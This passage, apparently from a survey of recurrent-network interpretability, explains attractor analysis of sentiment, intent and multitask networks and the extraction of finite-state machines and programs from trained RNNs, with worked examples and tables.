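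For a 100-unit decision network, a fitted equation with one variable was enough to capture both final decisions and the unstable point between them. For a 100-unit sine-wave network, two variables gave a stable cycle at 1.92 Hz, compared with 1.91 Hz in the full network. The predicted paths were less accurate than the frequency, with a relative error of about 0.5, perhaps because two waves with slightly different frequencies drift out of phase.

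Different methods have led to different explanations of how a 256-unit network remembers an angle. Earlier researchers found a ring of slow points and concluded that each point stores one angle. Marraffa and colleagues found only two fixed points on the ring, with the state drifting slowly from one towards the other. If they're right, the network would eventually forget the angle. Both explanations lead to nearly the same predictions over one short trial, so telling them apart would require a longer delay than the task does. Marraffa and colleagues' method needs at least one known fixed point to start from, so it extends the original search but doesn't replace it.

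### Why feed-forward networks have no direct equivalent

The search subtracts h from F(h, x), so both must lie in the same space. If a feed-forward layer turns 784 numbers into 256, its input cannot be subtracted from its output. The layer's Jacobian is not square either, so it has no eigenvalues, although researchers can still measure how much the layer stretches small changes in its input.

An apparent fixed point of a feed-forward layer depends on how the units are numbered, even when the layers have equal width. Suppose a layer with two units turns (0.3, 0.7) into (0.3, 0.7). If we swap the numbering of the two output units and adjust the next layer's weights to match, the network computes the same function, but the layer now turns (0.3, 0.7) into (0.7, 0.3). In a recurrent network, renumbering the units changes the state before and after the update in the same way. If g = R h are the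 new coordinates, a fixed point h* becomes R h*, and the Jacobian J becomes R J R⁻¹, which has the same eigenvalues.

Even if the states at two layers of a feed-forward network did match, this would mean little, because the next layer has different weights and would change the state. The network also stops after its last layer, so the state doesn't have a long run of steps in which to settle. Some of the tools still apply to feed-forward networks. A feed-forward ReLU network, for example, is exactly linear within each pattern of on and off units, so researchers can study how it responds to small changes in its input. They can also search for fixed points in models that apply the same layers repeatedly, such as looped transformers.

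## Which attractors do trained networks use to process sequences?

Recurrent networks trained to classify text often have continuous attractors. Their slow points form a line, a triangle or a flat sheet, and informative words push the state along this shape. Networks trained on tasks from neuroscience also have ring attractors, which store a direction, and separate point attractors, which store a category. The shape often depends on how many independent quantities the network has to track.

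### A line that adds up words

The standard example comes from *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, by Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues. They trained networks to decide whether a review is positive or negative, using 500,000 customer reviews from Yelp, 50,000 film reviews from IMDb and 11,855 sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, another collection of film reviews. On each collection they trained a plain recurrent network, a GRU, an LSTM and an update-gate network, which is a simpler design with one gate. Each network computes a score from its final hidden state:

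score = w · h(T) + b

A positive score means a positive review.

In the LSTM trained on Yelp, plots of individual units over time looked too complicated to interpret, but two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variation in its hidden states across 1,000 test reviews. A fixed-point search with zero input found about 500 slow points along a single curve, roughly parallel to the readout weights w. When the network started from states it had visited and received no more words, its hidden state almost stopped changing within a few steps. Zero input is a reasonable choice because the average word vector is very close to zero, and linearising around that average gave the same results.

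To see how a word affects the state, take a word x that the network reads k steps before the end of the review. Near the line, its effect on the final state is approximately

Σ λ_aᵏ r_a (ℓ_a · J_in x)

The input Jacobian J_in describes how a small change in the input changes the next state, so J_in x is the word's immediate effect on the state. The sum runs over the eigenvalues λ_a of the ordinary Jacobian, each of which has a left and a right eigenvector. The left eigenvector ℓ_a measures how much of the word's effect λ_a governs, and the right eigenvector r_a gives the direction in which that part persists.

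Most of these terms fade long before the end of the review. The slowest has a time constant of about 1,000 words, and the next two have time constants of about 100. The average Yelp review has about 175 words, so over that length the slowest term keeps about 84% of a word's effect and each of the next two keeps about 17%. If we keep only the slowest term, each word adds a nearly fixed amount, ℓ₁ · J_in x, to the state's position on the line. This amount is positive for words like "amazing", negative for words like "horrible" and close to zero for neutral words. The line runs parallel to w, so the readout converts the position directly into a score.

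A feed-forward model can calculate the same sum in one step. A bag-of-words model gives each word a fixed weight and adds up the weights, ignoring word order. Maheswaranathan and colleagues compared its accuracy with that of the recurrent networks:

| Reviews | Bag of words | Plain RNN | Update-gate | GRU | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 93.4% | 93.0% | 95.7% | 95.8% | 95.1% |
| IMDb | 88.5% | 87.1% | 88.0% | 86.9% | 86.9% |
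| Stanford | 79.7% | 78.1% | 77.7% | 80.3% | 80.1% |

On IMDb, the bag of words beat every recurrent network. The line attractor appeared in nearly every combination of network and dataset, but this may be due more to the task than to recurrent networks, since the task mostly requires adding up word scores. At least one network, the plain one trained on Yelp, also had an unstable oscillation.

The linear approximation predicts the LSTM's next state with an error of about 10%. These errors build up over a whole review, and Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that the approximation classified reviews much less accurately than the LSTM. However, a linear model trained directly on the task was only about 3% worse than the LSTM, so linear addition is nearly enough for the task. The line attractor is thus still a good description of what the LSTM does overall.

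### "Extremely good" and "not bad"

A bag-of-words model, which adds up fixed word scores, gets the sentiment of "not bad" wrong. In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo shuffled the words in each Yelp test review. This lowered the GRU's accuracy by about 4%, to roughly that of a bag-of-words model, so the GRU must use word order.

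To find out how, they first trained networks on a toy language. Its words had values from −2 ("awful") to +2 ("awesome"), with −1 for "bad" and +1 for "good". It also had two modifiers: "extremely" doubled the value of the next word, and "not" reversed the values of the next four. The network had to keep a running total. Suppose we apply these rules to a short review, "The food is extremely good. The service is not bad", and give every other word a value of 0:

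| Words read | Total without modifiers | Total with modifiers |
|---|---|---|
| The food is | 0 | 0 |
| extremely | 0 | 0 |
| good | +1 | +2 |
| The service is | +1 | +2 |
| not | +1 | +2 |
| bad | 0 | +3 |

Without modifiers, the review comes out neutral. In the trained network, "extremely" moves the state off the line to a place where J_in is different and "good" has about twice its usual effect. The state returns to the line after one word. "Not" moves the state off the line in another direction, to a place where "bad" pushes it towards the positive end, and the state stays off the line for four words. The same weights can therefore give a word different effects, because J_in depends on the current state.

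The GRU trained on Yelp works in a similar way. Among the 10,000 most common words, the largest changes in J_in came from words such as "not", "never" and "definitely", as well as "zero" and "five", which matter before "stars". Some were harder to explain, such as "poisoning". These words moved the state off the line almost entirely within a plane, with intensifiers on one side and negators on the other. The state returned to the line within about five to ten words.

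The best evidence that the GRU uses these movements is that accuracy fell when Maheswaranathan and Sussillo removed them from the state at every step. The drop was about as large as when they shuffled the words, while removing random directions had almost no effect. The two directions that contain most of the variation in the GRU's states do not show these movements at all, so someone who looked only at those two would have found the line but missed how the network handles "not".

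They then added what they had learned to a bag-of-words model. Modifiers now change the weights of later words by an amount that fades with distance, and words near the start and end of a review have extra weight. Accuracy on Yelp rose from 93.57% to 95.63%, compared with 95.84% for the GRU, so the additions closed about 90% of the gap. The augmented model is easier to interpret than a GRU, but it has 400 modifiers and several weights for each word, and it doesn't account for effects between distant parts of a review.

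The plain recurrent network responded little to modifiers, and shuffling the words hardly affected it. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo suspect that plain networks could use the same mechanism but don't learn it because they are hard to train.

### More classes give the attractor more dimensions

*The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs* (Aitken, Ramasesh et al., 2020) extended this work to tasks with more than two answers. For news articles on three topics, the states and slow points formed a flat triangle, with one corner for each topic. The word "football" pushes the state towards the sports corner, and most other words barely move it. The researchers had expected the states to fill a three-dimensional cube, with one dimension for the evidence for each topic.

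The triangle is flat because only relative evidence matters. Suppose an article has 5 points of evidence for sports, 3 for business and 2 for world news. Adding 10 points to each total would not change the answer, so the network needs to store only the two differences, 2 and 1. In general, a network choosing among N classes needs to store N − 1 differences. Aitken and colleagues confirmed this pattern for up to 10 classes in an artificial language.

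| Task | Quantities to store | Shape of the attractor |
|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | 1 | line |
| One of three topics | 2 | triangle |
| One of four topics | 3 | tetrahedron |
| One to five stars | 2 | flat sheet |
| Two emotions, each present or absent | 2 | square |

To predict star ratings, the networks used two dimensions rather than a single line from bad to good. These roughly matched how positive a word is and how intense it is. As a result, one "horrible" has a different effect from several uses of "poor", and "okay" counts as evidence for three stars.

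The researchers could also predict these shapes from the training data alone. They counted how often each word appeared in each class, then calculated how many directions they needed to describe the differences between words. For star ratings, two directions explained more than 95% of the variation. However, the data did not fully determine the shape. Penalising large weights more heavily during training reduced the number of dimensions, and the emotion data matched the predicted square only after the researchers had balanced the number of examples.

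### Clusters of intents

Intent detection means working out what a user wants from a request such as "Play twenties on Groove Shark". In *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026), Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo trained small plain networks, GRUs and LSTMs on SNIPS, a collection of requests with seven equally common intents. The rule from text classification predicts six dimensions. With 20 hidden units, four dimensions captured 95% of the variation in the plain network and the GRU, and five did in the LSTM. This number also changed with network size.

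The final states formed seven clear clusters, one for each intent, and the readout weights for each intent pointed almost directly at its cluster. It would be natural to guess that each cluster surrounds its own attractor. However, a search from more than 25,000 starting states found fewer stable points than intents:

| Network | Stable points | Saddles |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, 10 units | 5 | 16 |
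| Plain, 16 units | 4 | 9 |
| GRU, 10 units | 5 | 7 |
| GRU, 16 units | 3 | 4 |

Unless the search missed some attractors, the 16-unit GRU has only three for seven intents, so some intents must share one. If a long enough silence followed a request, the state would settle at one of the three and no longer fully identify the intent. This doesn't affect the task, because the network answers straight after the last word. The clusters therefore show where the state is at that point, not where it would settle.

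The researchers also trained a 64-unit GRU on ATIS, a collection of air travel requests in which about 74% of the examples have the same intent, asking about flights. Overall accuracy was 93.7%, but performance varied widely between intents. On a measure that combines missed cases with false alarms, where 1 is perfect, the network scored 0.97 for flights, which had 3,666 training examples, and 0 for meals, which had six. The states for meals and most other rare intents merged into one crowded region.

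The network failed differently on requests for flight numbers. Their states formed a fairly distinct cluster, but the readout weights for this intent were not aligned with it, and the network scored only 0.40. Questions about aircraft had no separate cluster, but their readout weights were well aligned, and the network scored 0.71. This distinction could be useful because fixing the readout is easier than retraining the whole network. However, the test set had only eight requests for flight numbers and nine questions about aircraft, so both scores are very uncertain.

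### Selecting which evidence to add up

Some tasks require a network to add up an input in one situation and ignore it in another. In *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013) trained two monkeys to judge either the main direction or the main colour of moving, coloured dots, depending on a cue. The monkeys answered by looking at one of two targets.

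The researchers recorded activity in the prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain involved in decisions. They found no sign that the brain filtered out the irrelevant evidence before it reached this area. They then trained a recurrent network on the same task. Its answers depended only on the relevant evidence. Mante and colleagues explain this with an approximate line attractor, which holds the evidence so far, and a "selection vector", which determines which input moves the state along the line. The selection vector is a left eigenvector, like ℓ₁ in the sentiment networks.

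A small example shows how this can work. Let a be the position on the line, and let m and c be the network's responses to motion and colour. When the cue asks about motion,

a(t+1) = a(t) + 0.5 m(t)

m(t+1) = 0.5 m(t) + motion input

c(t+1) = 0.5 c(t) + colour input

Both inputs enter the state, but only the one selected by the cue has a lasting effect. When the cue selects motion, a single motion input of 1 sets m to 1, then 0.5, then 0.25. Meanwhile a rises to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.88, approaches 1 and stays there. A colour input of 1 changes c in the same way but doesn't affect a. When the cue selects colour, c replaces m in the first equation.

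A trained network's weights don't change with the cue, so the change in selection vector has to come from the network's nonlinearity. The cue is a constant input that shifts the state to a region where the units' activation functions have different slopes, which changes the Jacobian and therefore the selection vector. The word "not" has a similar effect in the sentiment networks, but that effect wears off within a few words, while the cue stays on.

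It is less clear whether the monkeys' brains work this way. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, found two mechanisms that fit the recordings equally well. In one, the recurrent dynamics change with the cue, and in the other, the inputs change slightly. In *Recurrent dynamics of prefrontal cortex during context-dependent decision-making*, a network trained to reproduce both the monkeys' behaviour and the activity of individual recorded neurons had a grid of fixed points instead of a line attractor. A network can therefore solve the task without the attractor that Mante and colleagues found.

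### One network, fifteen tasks

In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) trained each network on 15 tasks. In MemoryPro, the network receives a direction, remembers it during a delay and then responds in the same direction, while in MemoryAnti it responds in the opposite direction. A separate input, the rule, specifies which task to do. Apart from noise, the inputs stay constant within each stage of a trial. *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* explains that this makes the networks well suited to fixed-point analysis.

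The networks used a ring of slow points to store a direction. In MemoryPro, the ring lay at right angles to the readout during the delay, so the network stored the direction without responding. When the signal to respond arrived, the ring rotated so that the state's position on it affected the output.

To find out whether two tasks use the same attractor, Driscoll and colleagues gradually changed one rule into the other:

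input = (1 − α) · rule A + α · rule B

They raised α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and searched for fixed points at each step. They counted the relevant points as shared if these moved smoothly from their positions in one task to their positions in the other. MemoryPro and MemoryAnti shared a ring. Two tasks that required sorting directions into categories shared a pair of separate attractors, which stored the category but not the exact direction. The researchers call such reusable parts dynamical motifs. Much larger networks without noise also reused motifs across tasks, so a shortage of units doesn't explain the sharing. The test gives stronger evidence that tasks share a motif than that they don't, because a break along this straight path doesn't rule out a smooth change along another.

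The researchers then tested whether the network depends on these motifs. In a 128-unit network, they grouped units by the stages of each task in which their activity varied most, then switched off one group at a time by setting its output to zero. Switching off a group linked to delayed responses harmed only tasks with a delayed response. In MemoryPro, the fixed points hardly moved while the network was receiving the direction, but at the response stage the ring no longer rotated far enough towards the readout. Switching off a group linked to opposite responses disrupted MemoryAnti but had little effect on the fixed points in MemoryPro.

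These lesions connect specific units to both an attractor and a behaviour, which a map of fixed points cannot do. But the boundaries between groups depended on an arbitrary cutoff, and for some tests the researchers combined neighbouring groups. The method also relied on units whose outputs are never negative. Networks with tanh units had similar motifs, but these were spread across units, so switching off a group of units would not have isolated a single motif.

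The motifs also helped predict what a network could learn quickly. Driscoll and colleagues froze a trained network's weights and taught it MemoryAnti by adjusting only a new rule input. A network that had learned just two tasks, one that required responding in the opposite direction and one that required remembering a direction, learned MemoryAnti about as well as a network that had learned all 14 other tasks. Networks that had never learned to give opposite responses took much longer or failed.

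None of the 15 tasks produced a repeating cycle or had continuously changing inputs. Text changes at every step, but the sentiment networks were still fairly easy to analyse, probably because most words barely change the hidden state.

### How the weights produce an attractor

Most of these explanations start with the Jacobian of a trained network. They show that an eigenvalue is close to 1, but not how the weights make it so. The connection is easy to see in a linear network of rank one, where W_ij = m_i n_j and κ = n · h:

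κ(t+1) = (n · m) κ(t) + n · U x(t)

The eigenvalue is n · m, where n is the selection vector. If n · m is exactly 1, the network adds up its inputs perfectly. Lowering n · m from 0.999 to 0.99 cuts the time constant from about 1,000 words to about 100, so a small error in the weights can greatly shorten the network's memory.

*Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling* (Zhang, Feng and Min, 2025) uses low-rank networks to study how a network selects the relevant input. An LSTM is harder to explain in this way because its gates change the strength of the connections between units at every step. Maheswaranathan and colleagues measured the slow eigenvalue of their LSTM but didn't trace it to particular gates or weights, so their account can't predict which weights someone could round or remove without shortening the network's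 memory.

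## Can a recurrent network be rewritten as a finite-state machine or a program?

Some recurrent networks can be rewritten as finite-state machines, especially small ones trained on tasks that need only a few memories. The three-bit network that Sussillo and Barak trained had eight attractors, and each pulse either left the state where it was or moved it to another attractor. A finite-state machine would predict almost everything that network does. It would be a table listing the next attractor for each pairing of the eight attractors with the six kinds of pulse, along with an output for each attractor.

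Any network that runs on a computer is technically a finite-state machine, because its numbers have limited precision. But 100 units stored as 32-bit numbers have 2³²⁰⁰ possible states, far too many to list. A useful rewrite therefore has to be a much smaller machine that gives the same outputs.

### Dividing the state space into regions

Researchers were already extracting finite-state machines from recurrent networks in the early 1990s, mostly using formal languages. A formal language is a set of strings, such as all strings of 0s and 1s with an even number of 1s. A network recognises the language if it accepts every string in the set and rejects all others. A language is regular if some finite-state machine can recognise it. In *Induction of Finite-State Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks*, Watrous and Kuhn trained second-order networks, which multiply the state by the input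 instead of adding the two, on simple regular languages. They then extracted finite-state machines from the trained networks.

A second-order network with a single unit can recognise strings with an even number of 1s:

h(t+1) = tanh(w h(t)), where w = 2 if the input is 0 and w = −2 if it is 1

Suppose the network starts at h = 0.3 and a positive state means "even". An input of 0 then keeps the sign of h, and an input of 1 reverses it. To extract a machine, we divide the range from −1 to 1 into four equal regions. We try both inputs from the starting state, note which regions they lead to, and do the same from every new region. In a version of the method that Omlin and Giles published in 1996, the first state found in a region stands for the whole region.

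| Region | First state found | Answer | Next region after a 0 | Next region after a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C (0 to 0.5) | 0.30 | even | D | A |
| D (0.5 to 1) | 0.54 | even | D | A |
| A (−1 to −0.5) | −0.54 | odd | A | D |

The state never enters the region between −0.5 and 0, so we can ignore that region. C and D give the same answer and lead to the same regions, so we merge them. That leaves a machine with two states, "even" and "odd", in which a 1 switches the state and a 0 leaves it unchanged.

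A bad choice of regions gives a wrong machine. Suppose we use only two regions, with the border at 0.85. The starting state, 0.3, is in the lower region. Both inputs lead to states in that region too, 0.54 and −0.54, so the search stops. The resulting machine has one state and classifies every string as even, and nothing in the procedure reveals the mistake.

Using more regions makes such mistakes less likely, but the number of regions grows quickly with the number of units. If we cut each unit's range in two, a network with 8 units, the size Omlin and Giles used, has 256 regions, and one with 50 units has about 10¹⁵. When Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav tried this on networks with at least 50 units in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017), they could not extract a complete machine in 1,000 seconds, and the unfinished machines often had more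 than 60,000 states. Other researchers instead cluster the hidden states that the network visits, but they usually have to choose the number of clusters in advance.

### How training can produce a small machine

van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, trained an ordinary network with 100 ReLU units to say whether a string has an even or odd number of 1s. The training data contained every string of up to ten digits. After each pass through the data, they extracted a machine by treating the hidden state after each string as a separate machine state, and combining two of these only if the hidden states coincided.

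The machine began with few states and random outputs. It then grew into a complete tree that fitted the training data, with a different state for each string, so the network had in effect memorised the answers. A full tree for strings of up to ten digits has 2,047 states. Around the time the training error reached zero, states began to merge, until every input led from one existing state to another. The error on longer strings then suddenly fell, and the network stayed accurate on strings of up to 10,000 digits.

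The states merged even though training rewarded only correct answers on short strings. Nearby hidden states give similar outputs, so when two strings need the same answer and the network gets only one right, moving the other string's state towards that one's reduces the error. Van Rossem and Saxe's theory predicts that two states can merge only if they need the same output after every continuation in the training data. All 103,460 pairs that merged met this condition. The theory also requires enough data and small initial weights, and it predicts that states reached by short strings may stay separate. The extracted machine can therefore have more than two states until someone merges the equivalent ones.

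A plain feed-forward network with ten inputs could memorise the same 2,047 answers, but it would have no rule for an eleventh digit. A recurrent network whose states have merged applies the same small table to each digit, however long the input is.

### Kolen's objection

In *Fool's Gold* (1993), Kolen argued that such machines can be illusions. By definition, two hidden states count as the same machine state only if they give the same outputs for every possible future input. Grouping nearby states into one region doesn't guarantee this.

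Kolen demonstrated the problem with a chaotic network that has three tanh units and no input. It outputs A when its first unit is negative and B otherwise. Kolen started it from 1,000 states inside a ball of radius 0.01. After one step they all gave B, but at step seven some gave A and others B, and by step 50 the states had spread over the whole attractor. A machine that treats the 1,000 starting states as one would need several possible next states for the same input, and using smaller regions would only delay the split.

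Kolen's other example is a white dot on a spinning bicycle wheel. An observer looks at regular intervals and writes r if the dot is on the right and l if it is on the left. This gives runs of r's followed by almost equally long runs of l's. The runs from wheels turning at many different speeds together form a context-free language, which no finite-state machine can recognise because doing so requires counting. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead of two, the language becomes context-sensitive, which is more complex. Kolen concludes that the complexity comes from the observer's choice of regions, not from the wheel.

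However, this example depends on letting the observer choose the symbols. In a trained classifier, the output weights determine which strings the network accepts, and dividing the state space differently can't change that. Every regular language also has exactly one smallest machine, so if two divisions both reproduce the network's answers on all strings, merging equivalent states will give the same machine from both. Kolen's objection is therefore strongest for chaotic networks and for machines that nobody has carefully compared with the network.

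A later theorem also limits the objection. According to *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026), Casey proved in 1996 that a network which robustly learns a regular language must organise its state space to match the language's finite-state machine. The one-unit network above does this by drawing its states towards +0.96 or −0.96. Das and Mozer changed the network instead. They assumed that a network's true state belongs to a finite set and that inaccurate weights add noise to it. Their design, DOLCE, clusters the states during training to remove this noise.

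Kolen thought clustering was safer in feed-forward networks because each layer keeps neighbouring states close together. Feed-forward layers can also move neighbouring states apart, but a ten-layer network can do this only ten times, while a recurrent network can do it at every step of a sequence of any length.

### Using the network as a teacher

Weiss and colleagues use L*, an algorithm that Angluin published in 1987, to avoid choosing all the regions in advance. L* learns a language from a "teacher" that indicates whether a given string belongs to the language and whether a proposed machine is correct. If the machine is wrong, the teacher must supply a counterexample, a string that the machine misclassifies.

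Suppose the language to be learned is the set of binary strings with an even number of 1s. The teacher accepts the empty string and rejects "1", so the machine needs at least two states. The teacher also accepts "0" and "11" and rejects "10", which is enough to fill in the transitions. L* then proposes this two-state machine, and the teacher checks whether it is correct.

Researchers can easily use a recurrent network as the teacher for single strings by running each string through it. Checking a whole machine against the network is harder, since there are infinitely many strings. Weiss and colleagues therefore build a second, rougher machine by dividing the hidden states into regions, starting with just one. When this machine and the L* machine classify a string differently, the researchers run the string through the network. If the L* machine is wrong, the string becomes a counterexample.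 If the rough machine is wrong, they split one of its regions. Every state in the final L* machine is therefore based on actual strings. But the two machines can classify every string the same way and still differ from the network, so a match between them doesn't prove that the L* machine is correct.

They first tested the method on the Tomita grammars, a common benchmark of seven small regular languages. It extracted the correct machine from each of seven GRUs in under two seconds. They then trained GRUs and LSTMs on 54 randomly generated languages, and the method recovered the exact language in 36 cases. In one other case it stopped too early, with a two-state machine that matched the network poorly.

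The method can also find errors that ordinary tests miss. A GRU trained to recognise balanced brackets classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly, but the method found an unbalanced string that the GRU accepted. An LSTM trained to recognise simple email addresses scored 100% on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings, yet it accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. The method did not show what rule the LSTM had learned instead, because the last complete machine it extracted had 134 states and was hardly better than guessing on the training strings.

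### Do hidden states cluster by meaning?

Extraction by clustering assumes that hidden states in the same cluster mean the same thing. Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023), in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*, tested this clustering hypothesis on 59 regular languages for which they knew the smallest finite-state machine. They trained 1,416 plain RNNs, GRUs and LSTMs, and analysed the 1,350 that were at least 80% accurate. They ran each string through the network and the correct machine to label every hidden state with the machine state it should represent.

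They then clustered the hidden states without using these labels, and measured how mixed each cluster was:

ambiguity = −Σ p log p

Here p is the share of the cluster's hidden states that belong to a given machine state, and the sum runs over all machine states. The base of the logarithm is the number of machine states, so ambiguity is 0 for a pure cluster and 1 for an even mixture. With two machine states, a cluster split 90 to 10 has an ambiguity of 0.47.

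A linear classifier given the labels separated the machine states perfectly in 91% of the networks. Clustering without labels was less reliable. When k-means used eight times as many clusters as machine states, all the clusters were pure in 58% of the networks. Its ambiguity averaged 0.018 but reached 0.67 in the worst case. Another method found pure clusters in nearly every network, but it sometimes needed about 1,500 clusters for 2,500 hidden states, which simplifies the network very little.

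GRUs produced the purest clusters and plain ReLU networks produced the most mixed ones, perhaps because ReLU states have no upper limit. Clusters also became less ambiguous as accuracy rose during training. Muškardin and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis holds in most of the cases they studied, but warn against relying on it alone in applications such as self-driving cars. They could measure how often clustering failed only because they had the correct finite-state machines, which researchers rarely have for networks trained on real data.

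A machine extracted using extra clusters can still be correct. For example, a network may have a separate cluster for each combination of machine state and most recent input. When the clusters were pure, Muškardin and colleagues could extract a machine with too many states and reduce it to the correct one.

### From a machine to a program

Even a correct finite-state machine can be hard to read if its transition table is long, and a program can often express the same rules more briefly. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) introduces MIPS, a method that turns recurrent networks into short Python programs. MIPS searches for the smallest network that solves a task perfectly, simplifies its weights, converts its hidden states into bits or whole numbers, and looks for formulas that reproduce the updates and outputs.

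MIPS looks for whole numbers by checking whether the gaps between hidden states are all multiples of one number. Suppose a one-unit network visits the states 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. All the gaps are multiples of 1.5, so we can write each state as 1.5k + 0.2, with k = 1, 2, 4 and 5. The program then only needs to track k. With more units, the states form a slanted grid, and MIPS looks for its directions and spacing.

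If the states instead form 2, 4 or 8 clusters, MIPS tries to read them as one, two or three bits. The network doesn't determine which cluster should be 00 and which 01, so MIPS tests every assignment and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. There are 24 assignments for two bits and 40,320 for three.

A network that adds two binary numbers, for instance, had four clusters, which stood for an output bit and a carry bit. At each step it reads one digit from each number, a and b, and MIPS found the rules

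new output = 1 if a + b + carry is odd, and 0 otherwise

new carry = 1 if a + b + carry is more than 1, and 0 otherwise

This is the usual method of adding with a carry. Michaud and colleagues used a program checker to prove that the extracted program adds any two binary numbers correctly. They didn't prove this for the network, which they had only tested on samples.

The simplification step can make the program much easier to read. One network had to add up the last five numbers. Without simplification, MIPS produced a program with starting values such as 198 and 483 and a confusing mix of additions and subtractions. After simplification, the program stored the last five numbers in five variables and added them up. Both programs behave the same, because a change of coordinates can make a hidden state look quite different without affecting the output.

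Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 tasks, and it solved 32, including the even-or-odd task. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, solved 30 when given examples of inputs and outputs, but failed on 13 of the tasks that MIPS solved. MIPS failed on some tasks because noise or nonlinearity blurred the grid of hidden states. It also failed when networks stored information in continuous variables, as they did when finding the most common number in a list. The benchmark included only tasks that a network had learned perfectly, and the search favoured very small networks, so the results are weak evidence of how well MIPS would work on networks that others have already trained.

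### Regions that the network supplies

Brenner, Hemmer and colleagues (2024), in *Almost-Linear RNNs Yield Highly Interpretable Symbolic Codes in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, designed a network whose equations already divide the state space into regions. It applies a ReLU to a small number P of its units and leaves the rest linear. Each on/off pattern of those P units defines one region, so there are at most 2ᴾ regions, far fewer than in an ordinary ReLU network. Giving each region a symbol turns the network's path through the state space into a string of symbols.

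A network with one ReLU unit shows how this works:

z(t+1) = 2z(t) − 4 max(0, z(t)) + 0.5

We can write L when z is negative and R when it is positive. If z starts at 1/6, it stays there and the code is RRRR…. If it starts at −0.1, it alternates between −0.1 and 0.3 and the code is LRLR…. Most other starting points between −0.5 and 0.5 give a code that never settles into a repeating pattern.

Brenner and colleagues prove that this correspondence holds for nearly all networks of this design whose states stay bounded. The code ends in one repeated symbol exactly when the state approaches a fixed point, and in a repeating pattern exactly when the state approaches a cycle. The equations determine the borders, which partly answers Kolen, but the designer still chooses P.

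However, the symbols don't turn a chaotic network into a finite-state machine. In the example above, either L or R can follow each symbol, so the present symbol doesn't determine the next one. A finite-state machine without input must also eventually repeat, so it can't reproduce a code that never repeats.

Brenner and colleagues trained these networks to imitate other systems, such as the Lorenz model of atmospheric convection. For this model and another chaotic system, training recovered the simplest piecewise-linear descriptions already known to mathematicians. A later paper, *Uncovering the Computational Roles of Nonlinearity in Sequence Modeling Using Almost-Linear RNNs* (Brenner and Koppe, 2026), reports that on sequence tasks, networks with few nonlinear units often match or beat fully nonlinear ones when data are scarce or the task involves switching between distinct modes. *Teacher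 Forcing as Generalized Bayes* (2026) notes that researchers can use the code to measure how often a network switches regions, how long it stays in each, and whether each region is stable.

### Machines that replace the network

Kolen accepted that the objection matters less if the aim is to build a machine and discard the network. Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 has this aim. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* uses clustering to build machines that turn one string into another. When the same input leads from states in one cluster to different clusters, the method keeps the most common transition and then splits states to resolve the remaining conflicts.

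*Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extracts finite-state machines from recurrent networks that choose actions with incomplete information about their surroundings. The machine has to match the network's decisions as closely as possible on sampled runs, and engineers can then check the machine with formal methods. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) handles very large or infinite sets of input symbols, for which a table with one column per symbol would be impractical or impossible.

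Muškardin and colleagues mention an earlier study in which the rules extracted from networks classified long strings more accurately than the networks did. Such rules are useful to someone who wants a reliable classifier, but they didn't accurately describe the networks' behaviour on those strings.

### Networks with no small machine

To reproduce a network that counts, a finite-state machine needs a separate state for each count. For the LSTM that recognised strings of n a's followed by n b's up to n = 256, the machine would need about 500 states, and that number grows with n. A short program with one counter can describe the same behaviour.

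A finite-state machine's table grows faster with nesting depth when there are several kinds of bracket. With only round brackets, the machine has to track how many are open, so ten states are enough for a depth of eight. With round and square brackets, it must also track their order, which takes 512 states at the same depth and 4,096 at a depth of eleven. A network can store the same list of open brackets compactly across its units, and *On Efficiently Representing Regular Languages as RNNs* (2024) reports that recurrent networks can represent nesting of limited depth efficiently.

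Weiss and colleagues saw this growth in their bracket networks, trained on strings nested up to eleven deep. Each proposed machine handled brackets up to a certain depth, and each counterexample added one more level. The extraction reached a depth of eight before it ran out of time. When they looked for counterexamples by random sampling instead, it reached only two or three. *Representation Beyond Finite States*, by Wiles, Blair and Bodén, describes networks that learned to predict languages for which no finite-state machine is sufficient, and that generalised in ways a machine extracted from the training strings would not.

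Networks that store a continuous quantity, or whose states drift slowly, don't have an obvious set of regions. Suppose we divide the line attractor of a sentiment network into regions of width 0.1, and a mildly positive word moves the state by 0.03. A machine that represents each region by its midpoint would stay in the same region however many of these words it read, while ten would move the network's state by 0.3. Narrower regions would fix this for words of that strength but not for weaker ones. The line attractor itself describes such a network better.

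## How complete an explanation of a recurrent network has anyone achieved?

Researchers have fully explained a recurrent network with 10 parameters and more or less explained one with 32, if a full explanation has to predict how often the network is right. By looser standards, they have explained much larger networks, including one that plans its moves in a puzzle game. The Python programs that Michaud and colleagues extracted are somewhere in between.

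### Predicting accuracy from the weights

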